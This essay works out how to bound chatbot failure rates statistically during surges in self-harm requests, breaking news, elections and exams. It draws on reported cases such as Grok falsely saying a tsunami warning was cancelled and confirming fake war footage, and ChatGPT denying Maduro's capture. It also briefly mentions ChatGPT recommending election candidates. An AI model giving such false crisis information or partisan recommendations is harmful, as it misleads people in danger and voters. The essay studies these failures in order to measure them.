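The clearest measured example of a surge in suicide searches followed Netflix's release of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, on 31 March 2017. San Diego State University's *Netflix's '13 Reasons Why' Linked to Suicidal Thoughts* (2017) describes how Ayers and other researchers collected US Google searches containing "suicide" up to 18 April. They excluded those that also contained "squad", to remove searches for the film *Suicide Squad*, and used earlier search trends to forecast what search volume would have been without the series.

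Searches were 19% higher than the forecast, which amounts to between 900,000 and 1.5 million extra searches in 19 days. Searches for suicide hotlines rose by 12% and searches for suicide prevention by 23%. Some searches about how to attempt suicide rose by as much as 26%. Because the comparison is with a forecast, anything else that affected these searches in those 19 days would be mistaken for an effect of the series.

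Other surges last much longer. In *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication*, Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024) found that US searches for harmful websites peaked in the week of a prominent news story about them and stayed high for six months. A developer that returned to its ordinary traffic assumptions after three weeks would have done so months too early.

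A crisis can also reduce searches about suicide. After the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, searches containing "suicide" were 22% below their expected level for 18 weeks, or about 7.8 million fewer searches, according to *Suicide-Related Internet Searches During the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Many people expected the pandemic to worsen mental health, so a developer who relied on intuition would probably have planned for an increase.

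Outbreaks and official statements can change what people ask about physical health and what answers they need, and traffic volume doesn't capture either change. During a measles outbreak, a question about a child's fever and rash may need a more urgent answer than it would have a month earlier. In September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, citing a link to autism that major medical organisations disputed. Tylenol questions collected that August would mostly have been about doses and side effects, so they would have been a poor test of how a chatbot handled the dispute.

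Searches, contacts with crisis services and suicides don't necessarily rise together. After the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, searches and young people's hospital and emergency admissions for suicidal reasons rose, but conversations with Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, fell. After the second season, these conversations rose markedly. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on the series, reports that researchers attributed the difference to the promotion of help-seeking before the second season. Annual cycles also differ, since suicides in many countries peak in spring or early summer, months after the winter peak in mental-health searches.

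One reason is that searches, crisis contacts and deaths involve different people. A search may come from someone at risk, a worried parent, a student or a viewer who has just finished an episode. Calls and texts to a crisis service depend on whether people know about it and feel able to use it. Deaths are much rarer than either and depend on many things besides the number of people in distress.

Chatbot conversations could follow yet another pattern. A search is usually a few words, but a person may talk to a chatbot about the same crisis for hours, so the share of messages about crises can rise without any increase in the number of people in crisis. Someone may also confide in a chatbot when they wouldn't search for information or contact a hotline. And if a chatbot successfully refers people to a crisis service early, they may send fewer messages. The search studies can help planners choose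 which surges to prepare for, such as a 25% rise, but they don't estimate chatbot traffic.

### A separate bound for self-harm

Suppose a service receives 1 billion requests a month, of which 0.05% concern self-harm, and that 1% of the replies to these requests fail, compared with 0.01% of all others. These failure rates are invented. The number of self-harm requests then rises by a quarter while total traffic stays the same.

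| Month | Self-harm requests | Failures on self-harm | Failures on everything else | Failures per million requests overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 5,000 | 99,950 | 105.0 |
| Surge | 625,000 | 6,250 | 99,938 | 106.2 |
| Surge, with twice the failure rate on self-harm | 625,000 | 12,500 | 99,938 | 112.4 |

The surge adds 1,250 failures on self-harm, an increase of 25%, but raises the overall failure rate by only 1.2%. If the failure rate on self-harm also doubles, two and a half times as many people receive a bad reply, yet the overall rate rises by only 7%. A small change in accuracy on recipes or code could hide that increase completely.

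Even if self-harm requests failed 1,000 times as often as others, the 25% surge would raise the overall failure rate by only about 8%. A dangerous reply to a suicidal person would also count the same in that rate as a wrong cooking time.

A tight upper bound on the overall failure rate can also leave the rate for self-harm requests loosely bounded. By the 3/*n* rule, a test of 300,000 random requests without a failure bounds the overall rate at 1 in 100,000. Only about 150 of those requests would concern self-harm, so the bound for self-harm alone is 3/150, or 2%.

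The overall bound leads to the same number. If every failure the bound allows fell on a topic with share *s*, that topic's failure rate could be as high as the overall bound *B* divided by *s*:

*B* / *s* = 0.00001 / 0.0005 = 2%

A test that finds a very low failure rate for the service as a whole therefore does not rule out a 2% failure rate in replies about self-harm. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, 0.05% of messages was about 9.2 million a week, and 2% of those would be about 184,000 failures a week.

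A topic this rare and serious needs its own bound, calculated from a sample of requests on that topic. If the tester checked 3,000 self-harm requests and found no failures, the bound would be 0.1%, a twentieth of the bound from the general test, using a hundredth as many prompts. The bound would still hold if these requests rose by 25%, as long as they were of the same kind, although the number of failures it allows would also rise by 25%.

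The mix of requests may change, though. After *13 Reasons Why*, some searches about how to attempt suicide rose by 26% and searches for hotlines rose by 12%, so the ratio of method searches to hotline searches rose by about an eighth. A chatbot could handle one kind of request well and the other badly, so the tester should report results separately for people who ask for help, people who seek harmful information and people whose messages contain only indirect signs of risk.

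Indirect signs are also the hardest to sample. Finding 3,000 self-harm messages in ordinary traffic would mean searching about 6 million messages, which only an automated system could do. If that system missed one self-harm message in five, the bound would not cover the missed messages. These are likely to be the subtle ones, which the chatbot may also fail to recognise. To cover them, a developer would need people to read a random sample of unflagged messages, or clinicians to write test conversations in which the signs of risk are easy to miss.

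## Breaking news and sudden crises

An unscheduled event such as an attack or an earthquake can raise a chatbot's failure rate in two ways. Many people ask about the event, and more of the replies are wrong because it happened after the model's training data ended or because early reports conflict. The two effects multiply, as in the invented election week.

### How many people ask

Outsiders know little about the size of these surges. MPR News (2025) noted that social media companies and chatbot makers had not shared data on how often people ask chatbots about current events. The main exception is xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users of the social network X can tag Grok under a post, and it replies publicly, so researchers can count the replies.

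Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2025) found about 450,000 Grok posts from 12 to 15 June. A language model classed nearly 130,000 of them, or 29%, as related to the conflict. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025, and 9.5% concerned war. The two studies used different labels and languages, so a tripling of the share is only a rough guess.

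The next war produced a similar figure. On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. If mentions on other topics stayed at their usual level, the war accounted for the extra 530,000, or 29% of the day's total. But some mentions come from people talking about Grok rather than to it, and X as a whole was setting usage records that week.

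Counts from later surges may be harder to compare. Wack and Warren (2026) point out in *Fact-check?* that X now answers only paying subscribers when demand is high. This limit hides part of the surge and changes whose questions get a reply.

A surge in questions also does not necessarily mean that more people have the problem they are asking about. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu-like illness in the United States from the volume of certain searches, using a model fitted to earlier years. At the peak of the 2012–13 winter, its estimate was about twice the official figure. Google blamed heavy news coverage for prompting many people who weren't ill to search for flu. David Lazer and colleagues argued in 2014 that changes to Google's search engine had also contributed, and that the estimates had been too high in most weeks since August 2011.

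Suppose that in quiet months half the people who ask a chatbot about measles have a sick child at home. During an outbreak that leads the news, most of the people asking may instead be people worried by the news. A developer who tested the chatbot on a sample from the quiet months would then have tested it on the wrong mix of questions.

### An event the model has never heard of

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, why this had happened. Claude and Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT denied that any invasion or capture had happened, and Perplexity's reply suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation.

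Nobody has published how many people got these answers, but ChatGPT's error may have lasted only a few hours. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that he tried it a couple of hours later and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem.

WIRED attributed the errors to training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. ChatGPT could already search the web, and it did so and answered correctly when the magazine's Tow Center repeated the question on 5 January. The Tow Center concluded that, on the first morning, the software that decides when to search had failed.

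That seems right about the immediate cause, since OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The repeat test is weaker evidence that the decision to search is erratic, because OpenAI could have fixed this case in between. Perplexity gave another explanation, that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it. If so, the most surprising events are especially risky, because honest questions about them look like hoaxes.

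Before the next event, a developer can find out where a model's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes 1,713 questions about events of the previous five years, hand-picked so that the answers were hard to predict before the news reported them. The dates at which a model's accuracy drops sharply show roughly where its training data thins out. The model depends on search for almost all news after those dates.

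### Early reports that conflict or change

Search helps less when the available reports are wrong. A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on Wednesday 10 September 2025. Grok at first treated the video of the shooting as a joke. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that by Thursday morning Grok's replies acknowledged the death but still referred to an unrelated "meme video". Yet CBS News found a dozen Grok posts from that Thursday saying Kirk was alive. An error like this has no single end time, because users asking on the same day can get different answers.

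Before the authorities released the suspect's name, at least ten Grok posts named the wrong person. Late on Thursday evening, Google's AI Overview wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for. The error was gone by Friday morning. By then people were asking about the real suspect, and Grok was giving contradictory answers about his party registration.

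These counts can't be turned into a failure rate without the total number of replies about the killing. They may also exaggerate how badly Grok did relative to its competitors, because reporters can search Grok's public posts for mistakes, while a wrong answer in a private ChatGPT conversation usually becomes public only if the user shares it.

Sometimes the correct answer changes within hours. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast. Authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time and kept it in force until after 10:30 p.m. That evening, Grok repeatedly told users that authorities had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after making that claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

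Someone in a flood zone could have died because of a wrong answer, though the waves did little damage. Grading replies requires a timestamp for both the reply and the fact it is checked against. "The warning is still in force" was correct for nearly eight hours and then became false, so a grader using the next morning's facts would mark correct replies as failures.

### Fake and real footage of a war

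The best measurement of a repeated error comes from the June 2025 conflict. An AI-generated video of a ruined airport, presented as Tel Aviv's, drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 replies. DFRLab found that 31% of the early replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed damage at a different airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other.

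The early replies are those Grok posted before X displayed a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. The note was visible by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note as evidence that the video was fake in 67 replies, though it still called the footage real in some others. Since those 67 replies came after the note, at most 245 replies came before it, and at most about 76 people received a false confirmation of the Tel Aviv story before the note appeared.

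Heavy traffic doesn't always produce errors. A post claiming that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel drew more than four million views. DFRLab checked over 170 of Grok's replies about it, and they consistently said that Grok could not verify the claim.

Errors can also persist after someone corrects them. During the 2026 war, Grok told users that a genuine video of fires along drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 California wildfire. RTÉ reports that Grok repeated this claim after users added corrections and X's head of product told it to revise its answer.

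Rejecting real footage may be as common a risk as accepting fakes. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts users asked about and judged 51.4% of them true. The verdicts are Grok's own, but Perplexity's model agreed with about four in five of those it could check. A test built only from false claims would therefore miss errors where a model rejects something true, like the one about Tehran.

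### Tests of accuracy on the news

Case reports can't show how often chatbots get the news wrong, because reporters write about the failures. Several groups have run systematic tests, some on same-day events and others on news in general.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of fresh events in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles daily from six regional BBC services and had a language model turn them into 150 multiple-choice questions a day. They put all 2,100 questions to six models with web search on, usually within a day of publication.

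Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims that are still circulating, just before publishing a fact check of each claim and again afterwards.

Two other tests cover news in general. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four chatbots on 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. The test's AI judges agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess 3,000 answers from four assistants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. DW, one of the broadcasters, breaks down the problems by type.

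| Test | Material | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | Same-day events | Wrong option out of five | 4.4% to 31.0%, depending on the model |
| Suzgun and colleagues, open answers, one day in April | Same-day events | Wrong answer in the model's own words | About 29% |
| Full Fact | Circulating claims | Major error | 39 errors in five months, no rate |
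| Forum AI | News in general | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | News in general | Major factual error | 20% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | News in general | Any significant issue | 45% |

Error rates depend too much on question format for the table to show that chatbots do as well on fresh events as on older ones. On the April day when Suzgun and colleagues used both formats, removing the answer options raised the error rate from 13% to about 29%.

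The length of the answer matters as well. If each factual claim has a chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *c* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*c*

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 2% with one claim and 33% with twenty. A chatbot that writes long, detailed answers can do badly on Forum AI's measure even if it rarely gets the main point wrong.

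This may help explain why the two largest tests from 2026 rank the chatbots so differently. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT was by far the most accurate, with errors in about 9% of answers, and Grok was the worst at 43%. On the BBC questions, Grok 4 was right 95% of the time and GPT-5 only 85%. The tests probably also used different versions of the models. Developers can't apply a breaking-news failure rate from one of these tests to another chatbot or another style of question.

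To isolate the effect of freshness, a tester would have to ask the same questions an hour, a day and a week after the event. Full Fact's trial comes closest to this, but Full Fact has published only the errors, not the number of questions. Of the 39 errors, 33 came before the fact check appeared and six came after.

### What web search repairs

When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the US and Canadian questions about the day's news with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing would have given 20%, so the models could often work out an answer from what they already knew about the people and places involved. They would presumably have done much worse on an event as unexpected as Maduro's capture.

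Most of the remaining errors come from the search. Of 1,497 wrong answers in the main test, 39% occurred because the model found nothing suitable, and 33% because it relied on a source about the same subject with different details. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered from the English sources. During a fast-moving story, a three-hour-old article could mislead a model in the same way.

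Accurate reports can make a fake more convincing. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, some of its replies called the video genuine. As evidence, they cited real CBS News, Newsweek and CNN coverage of Iranian strikes, but none of those outlets had reported on the video.

Search also gives little protection when the question itself contains a factual mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about real events, for example by asking about the survivors of an avalanche when the article described the victims. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. The test used 100 questions per model, written to mislead, so real users probably cause fewer errors. But in the first hours of a crisis, many people ask questions based on rumours, and a test that includes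 only questions with correct premises would miss the resulting failures.

Chatbots don't always use a correction after it is published. After Full Fact debunked a fake picture from a Ryanair flight, every model that had called it real gave the right answer. For five other claims, at least one model repeated its error after the fact check was published. In a sixth case, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

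OpenAI and Google object that Full Fact used APIs instead of the consumer products. OpenAI adds that giving a model a link to a post is different from giving it the image, and Google says the Gemini models were out of date. Google also retested the claims on its own website and found that Gemini consistently debunked them. These are fair points about the size of the problem, but Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the results can't show what users were told when the claims were new.

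### One wrong fact, many failures

Failures about an event come in clusters because thousands of people ask about the same fact. If a chatbot has that fact wrong, this one error causes thousands of failures.

Suppose 50 events a year each prompt 10,000 questions, and for each event there is a 1% chance that the chatbot gets the central fact wrong for everyone who asks. The expected number of failures is 5,000 a year. But the chance of a year without any is 0.99^50, or 61%, and a year with any failures has at least 10,000. If each question failed independently, a year without failures would be practically impossible. A developer with a clean record on breaking news may therefore have been lucky.

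Clusters also weaken the bound from a clean test. The 3/*n* rule needs independent draws, and 3,000 replies about ten events are not 3,000 independent draws. A common correction replaces *n* with an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of replies per event, and *ρ* measures how alike the replies about one event are in whether they fail. It is 0 if failures fall at random across events and 1 if a chatbot's replies about each event are either all right or all wrong. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide when a test finds no failures.

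| Similarity of replies about one event (*ρ*) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.18 | 55 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The middle value comes from the two claims that DFRLab followed in detail. Grok's replies failed 31% of the time on the airport video and apparently never on the Iranian general. The average is 15.5%, and the variance between the two claims is 0.024. Dividing that variance by 0.155 × 0.845 gives *ρ* ≈ 0.18. Two claims that caught researchers' attention are far too few to estimate *ρ*, but even a modest value makes the bound about fifty times looser. Tightening it would take replies about new events, because more replies about the same ten would barely help.

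Ordinary accuracy tests tend to hide this. In the February test, GPT-5's daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, which is what chance alone would produce with 150 questions a day and an average of 85%. The other leading models' accuracy also varied about as much as expected by chance. But the questions were spread over as many as 90 articles a day, so no single event could account for many of the errors. Real users' questions are much less evenly spread, so a test that gives every story equal weight can miss a bad day that most users would notice.

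Results can differ depending on whether posts or requests are counted. Counting each post once, Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51.4% of posts true. The share fell to 46.9% when they counted every request, because posts that Grok rated false received more requests on average. A failure rate per request should count every request, while a tester deciding how many different claims to check needs to know the number of posts.

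Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because different companies' models often fail on the same item. In 15 of the 33 errors that Full Fact recorded before publication, chatbots from at least two companies got the claim wrong. Grok and ChatGPT both mistook a fire near Glasgow's Central Station for one in Tel Aviv. Suzgun and colleagues found that models from all four companies they tested gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions, and suspect the models share a weakness in searching for Hindi sources.

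A developer is also unlikely to find a cluster of failures by reading random samples. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and reviewers read 1,000 of them, a cluster of 10,000 failures would contribute 0.1 requests to the sample on average, so the reviewers would miss it about 90% of the time. Grouping requests by subject and checking the fastest-growing groups would be far more efficient, because a reviewer who establishes the relevant fact once can use it to judge thousands of replies.

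One correction can also repair thousands of replies if it arrives before most people have asked. But posts on X often don't get one, and only 3.3% of those that Wack and Warren studied had a Community Note visible to ordinary users.

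## Yearly bound or a bound for each period

Failures on prompts about news, elections and exams tend to come in bursts, so a service can have a low failure rate over a year and a much higher one for two weeks. A yearly bound limits the rate averaged over the year's requests, and a period bound limits the rate within one named period. The yearly bound needs far fewer prompts, but it only loosely limits the rate in a short period.

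### What a yearly bound guarantees

Let *v*ⱼ be the share of the year's requests that fall in period *j*, and *F*ⱼ the failure rate in that period. The yearly failure rate is then

*F* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · *F*ⱼ

A service that receives *N* requests a year has an expected *N* · *F* failures a year. A yearly bound *U* therefore caps the expected number at *U* · *N*, however unevenly the failures fall across the seasons. If the bound is 1 in 100,000 and the service receives 1.2 billion requests a year, the cap is 12,000 expected failures.

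The cap applies to the expected number of failures. The actual number could be well above or below 12,000, because one wrong fact about a news event can cause 10,000 failures by itself. If failures were independent, the actual number would almost always be within about 2% of the expected number.

### When failure rates vary during the test

In the derivation of the 3/*n* rule, every prompt had the same chance of failing. That is unrealistic over a year, but the rule still holds if the tester spreads the prompts over the year in proportion to traffic.

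The simplest way to do this is to draw each prompt at random from the whole year's requests. Each draw then fails with probability *F*, and the original derivation applies unchanged. A tester might instead fix the numbers in advance and take, say, 4% of the prompts from a period with 4% of the requests. The chance of a test without failures is then

Πⱼ (1 − *F*ⱼ)^(*n* · *v*ⱼ)

where Π means that the terms for all periods are multiplied together. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means shows that this chance is never higher than it would be with a constant failure rate. A weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so

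Πⱼ (1 − *F*ⱼ)^*v*ⱼ ≤ Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · (1 − *F*ⱼ) = 1 − *F*

Raising both sides to the power *n* shows that the chance of a clean test is at most (1 − *F*)^*n*. If the yearly rate is above the bound, a clean test still happens at most 5% of the time. Uneven rates make the bound slightly more conservative.

For example, suppose the yearly failure rate is 1% and the tester uses 300 prompts. With a constant rate, the chance that all 300 pass is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If every failure falls in a period with 4% of the traffic, the rate in that period is 25%. The test has 12 prompts from that period, and the chance that all 12 pass is 0.75^12, or 3.2%. For yearly rates near 1 in 100,000, the two chances are practically equal.

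A similar result holds for tests that find some failures. In *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, Hoeffding (1956) compared trials with equal and unequal probabilities but the same expected total. The total varies most when the probabilities are equal. His theorems imply that *k* or fewer failures are also most likely when the rates are equal, as long as the expected number of failures is at least *k* + 1. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound meets this condition when failures are rare, so it stays valid when rates vary. After one failure, for instance, the bound corresponds to about 4.7 expected failures, and the condition requires only two.

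The proportions matter much more than the variation. Suppose a period has 4% of the year's requests but supplies only 1% of the test prompts, or 3,000 out of 300,000. If all the year's failures fall in that period, at 25 per 100,000 requests, the yearly rate is 1 in 100,000. The test would find no failures 47% of the time, compared with 5% if the prompts were sampled in proportion to traffic. If every prompt came from outside that period, the test would never find a failure.

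The same reasoning covers model updates, as long as the version in use at the time answers each prompt. But the bound describes the year the tester collected the prompts. Applying it to the next year means assuming that requests, facts and models will be similar then.

### The rate that a yearly bound allows in one period

The calculation that limited the failure rate for self-harm requests also works for periods. A yearly bound *U* limits the rate in a period with share *v* to

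*U* / *v*

If the yearly failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the rate in a period with 4% of the traffic is at most 0.00001/0.04, or 25 in 100,000. The test prompts from that period alone give the same bound, because 12,000 of the 300,000 come from it, and 12,000 prompts without a failure give a bound of 3/12,000.

The next table applies this to a clean test of 300,000 prompts, assuming equal traffic every day.

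| Period | Share of the year's requests | Prompts from that period | Highest failure rate allowed, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 25% | 75,000 | 4 |
| One month | 8.3% | 25,000 | 12 |
| About two weeks | 4% | 12,000 | 25 |
| One week | 1.9% | 5,800 | 52 |
| One day | 0.27% | 820 | 365 |

Only one period can reach its limit. If an election fortnight ran at 25 per 100,000, the failure rate for the rest of the year would have to be zero, which is hard to believe. If the rest of the year ran at 0.5 per 100,000, the fortnight could reach at most 13, because (1 − 0.96 × 0.5)/0.04 = 13. But a developer can rarely use this tighter limit, because a clean test gives no evidence that the failure rate in the rest of the year is above zero.

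A contrast of that size between one period and the rest of the year is conceivable. In the invented election week, voting questions became five times as common and five times as likely to fail, and the overall rate rose thirteenfold. Such a week could occur without violating the yearly bound, so a reader would be wrong to take "below 1 in 100,000" as a promise about every week.

### The price of period bounds

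A tester needs 300,000 clean prompts from a period to bound its failure rate at 1 in 100,000, however long the period is. Separate bounds for an election fortnight, an exam fortnight and the remaining weeks would therefore require 900,000 prompts, and separate bounds for all 52 weeks would require 15.6 million.

Enlarging the yearly test to cover a short period would take even more prompts. Only 4% of the prompts fall in the fortnight, so the test would need 7.5 million to include 300,000 from it.

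In return, the period bound sharply lowers the cap on failures in that fortnight, which has 48 million of the year's 1.2 billion requests. The yearly bound allows all 12,000 of the year's expected failures to fall in the fortnight, while a period bound of 1 in 100,000 allows 480.

But the extra prompts hardly improve the yearly bound. With 300,000 clean prompts from each fortnight and 300,000 from the rest of the year, the yearly bound is 0.92 per 100,000. If the tester spread the same 900,000 prompts in proportion to traffic, it would be 0.33. The rest of the year holds 92% of the traffic, but the tester has only 300,000 prompts from it, up from 276,000 in the original yearly test.

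A developer could save money by accepting a looser bound for the fortnight. A bound of 5 in 100,000 requires 60,000 prompts, and the yearly test already includes 12,000 of them. Adding the other 48,000 would make the test 16% larger and cut the failure rate permitted during the fortnight from 25 to 5 in 100,000.

Some services receive too few requests in a period to fill the sample, however much they can spend. The three computer science courses that Liu and colleagues studied produced about 20,000 questions in a semester, so an exam week could not have supplied 300,000 real ones. A large service would have enough requests in an election fortnight, but thousands of them might concern the same few facts, which would weaken the bound just as clusters of news questions do.

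### Several periods at once

A tester who makes several claims usually has to allow for the greater chance that at least one is wrong. If three independent bounds each have a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them is.

A clean test needs no such correction. Let *n*ⱼ be the number of prompts from period *j*. The expected number of failures in the whole test is Σⱼ *n*ⱼ · *F*ⱼ. If this total were above 3, a clean test would occur less than 5% of the time. A clean result therefore supports the claim that the total is at most 3, and no single period can contribute more than the total. For every period, then,

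*F*ⱼ ≤ 3/*n*ⱼ

All these bounds follow from one claim, so they share a single 5% chance of error, whether the sample is 300,000 prompts spread over the year or 900,000 split among three periods.

Now suppose the 300,000 prompts produce five failures, none of them in the election fortnight. The exact yearly bound is then 3.5 in 100,000, and dividing it by 0.04 gives a limit of 88 in 100,000 for the fortnight. This limit still needs no correction because it uses only the total count, but it is very loose because it doesn't account for the absence of failures in the fortnight.

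The fortnight's own count, zero in 12,000, gives the much tighter bound of 25 in 100,000. If the tester calculates such bounds for three periods and claims that all three hold, each needs a smaller chance of error. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of periods *m*. The bound for a period without failures becomes

ln(*m* / 0.05) / *n*ⱼ

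For three periods, the corrected bound is about 4.1/*n*ⱼ, so the fortnight's bound rises from 25 to 34 in 100,000. For 52 weeks, it is 6.9/*n*ⱼ. The correction is a small burden compared with collecting prompts for each week.

A tester needs the correction to claim that every period stayed below its bound. The ordinary bound is enough if, before the test, the tester named a single period, such as the election fortnight, and makes a claim about that period alone.

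### The case for period bounds

If every failure does the same harm whenever it happens, only the yearly total matters. Twelve thousand failures in a fortnight would be no worse than 12,000 spread over the year. The case for bounds for each period therefore depends on failures doing more harm when they come close together or at a particular time.

Failures could plausibly do more harm when they are concentrated, for example in one election. If 12,000 people received wrong polling places over a year of many local elections, each election might lose a few votes. The same number in one close race could change the result. But a fortnight's failures would normally be spread over many places and subjects, and only some would concern voting. Because a period bound on all requests limits only the total number of failures, 480 wrong recipes count the same as 480 wrong polling places.

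People who correct mistakes can also become overloaded. Spread over the year, 12,000 failures are 33 a day. In a fortnight they are about 820 a day. Suppose each failure leads someone to phone an election office, and the offices together can put 100 callers right each day. In the first case everyone gets the right answer in time, while in the second about 10,500 people don't. The yearly total is the same in both cases. (The capacity and the assumption that everyone phones are invented.)

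Aircraft designers already allow for a similar limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lets manufacturers count on a crew to correct a failure if the crew can recognise it and the work isn't excessive. If the crew can't manage the necessary actions, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

One reply is that helpers can prepare for a scheduled event. Election offices can hire extra staff before a vote, and a university can add tutors before exams. The argument for a period bound is stronger for an earthquake or an outbreak, when nobody has had time to prepare. But a developer cannot collect the prompts for those events in advance, so it cannot have a period bound when it needs one.

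Fixed dates are a better argument. A voter who gets a wrong registration deadline in spring has months to discover the mistake, but the same reply in the last days before the real deadline can keep that person from voting. This kind of failure is realistic, since Claude has given wrong deadlines for Michigan.

An alternative is to keep the yearly bound but count each such failure ten or a hundred times, so that the rate reflects the greater harm. But people would have to agree on the weights, and a developer could choose weights that suited its results. A separate bound for the last fortnight needs no weights, although someone still has to decide how low it should be.

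The argument from fixed dates supports a bound on a narrower set of requests than the whole fortnight's. Suppose voting questions make up 5% of the fortnight's requests. A period bound of 1 in 100,000 would still allow them to fail at 20 in 100,000, because the *U*/*v* calculation also applies to topics within a period. The yearly test alone gives a much looser bound. Of its 300,000 prompts, 12,000 come from the fortnight and 600 of those concern voting, so the bound on voting questions is 3/600, or 0.5%.

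### The case against period bounds

Cost is the most obvious objection. Tripling the number of prompts is expensive if people have to check the replies, and the developer might prevent more failures by spending the money on fixing known problems. This is a good argument against bounding all 52 weeks separately. It is a weaker argument against one or two looser bounds for periods when failures do unusual harm, since the earlier example needed only 16% more prompts.

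The start and end of a period are also partly arbitrary. An election period could begin at the registration deadline, when early voting opens or a week before election day. It could end when the polls close or when the last race has a result. The choice can change the findings. ChatGPT recommended candidates more often in the week after the 2026 midterms than before them, so a period that ended on election day would have missed the increase.

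Shorter periods don't remove the problem. With equal traffic every day, a bound of 1 in 100,000 over a fortnight still allows a rate of 14 in 100,000 on one day. A tester could instead bound every stretch of 14 consecutive days by drawing about 21,400 prompts a day. If no prompt failed, the bound would cover all these overlapping fortnights without a correction, but the test would take 7.8 million prompts a year. For scheduled events, it is more practical to divide the periods at dates that someone else has set, such as the registration deadline and the closing of the polls. These borders may still be imperfect, but the developer has not chosen them to suit its results.

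The tester might also choose the periods after seeing the results. This does no harm if the test had no failures, because the limit of 3/*n*ⱼ then holds for every possible period at once, but it can be seriously misleading if there were failures.

Suppose a tester uses about 5,800 prompts in each of 52 weeks, and the true failure rate is 69 in 100,000 all year. An average week has four failures in the test, and any given week has a 1.8% chance of having none. Over 52 weeks, however, there is a 62% chance of at least one week without failures. A tester who picked that week and reported a bound of 52 in 100,000 would understate the true rate.

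The tester can prevent this by naming the periods before the test, or by fixing the full list of periods in advance and publishing the results for every one with the Bonferroni correction. If an unexpected event makes a new period important, the tester can still divide the bound from the total count by that period's share of traffic. The resulting bound may be too loose to be useful, but choosing the period late does not make it invalid.

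### Yearly and daily limits on air pollution

The United States has both a yearly and a daily limit for fine particles, the particles in soot and smoke that are 2.5 micrometres wide or less. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency lowered the yearly limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air and left the daily limit at 35.

On 26 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the yearly limit and refused the EPA's request to strike it down, as Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. In July a district court ordered the EPA to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that violate the limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

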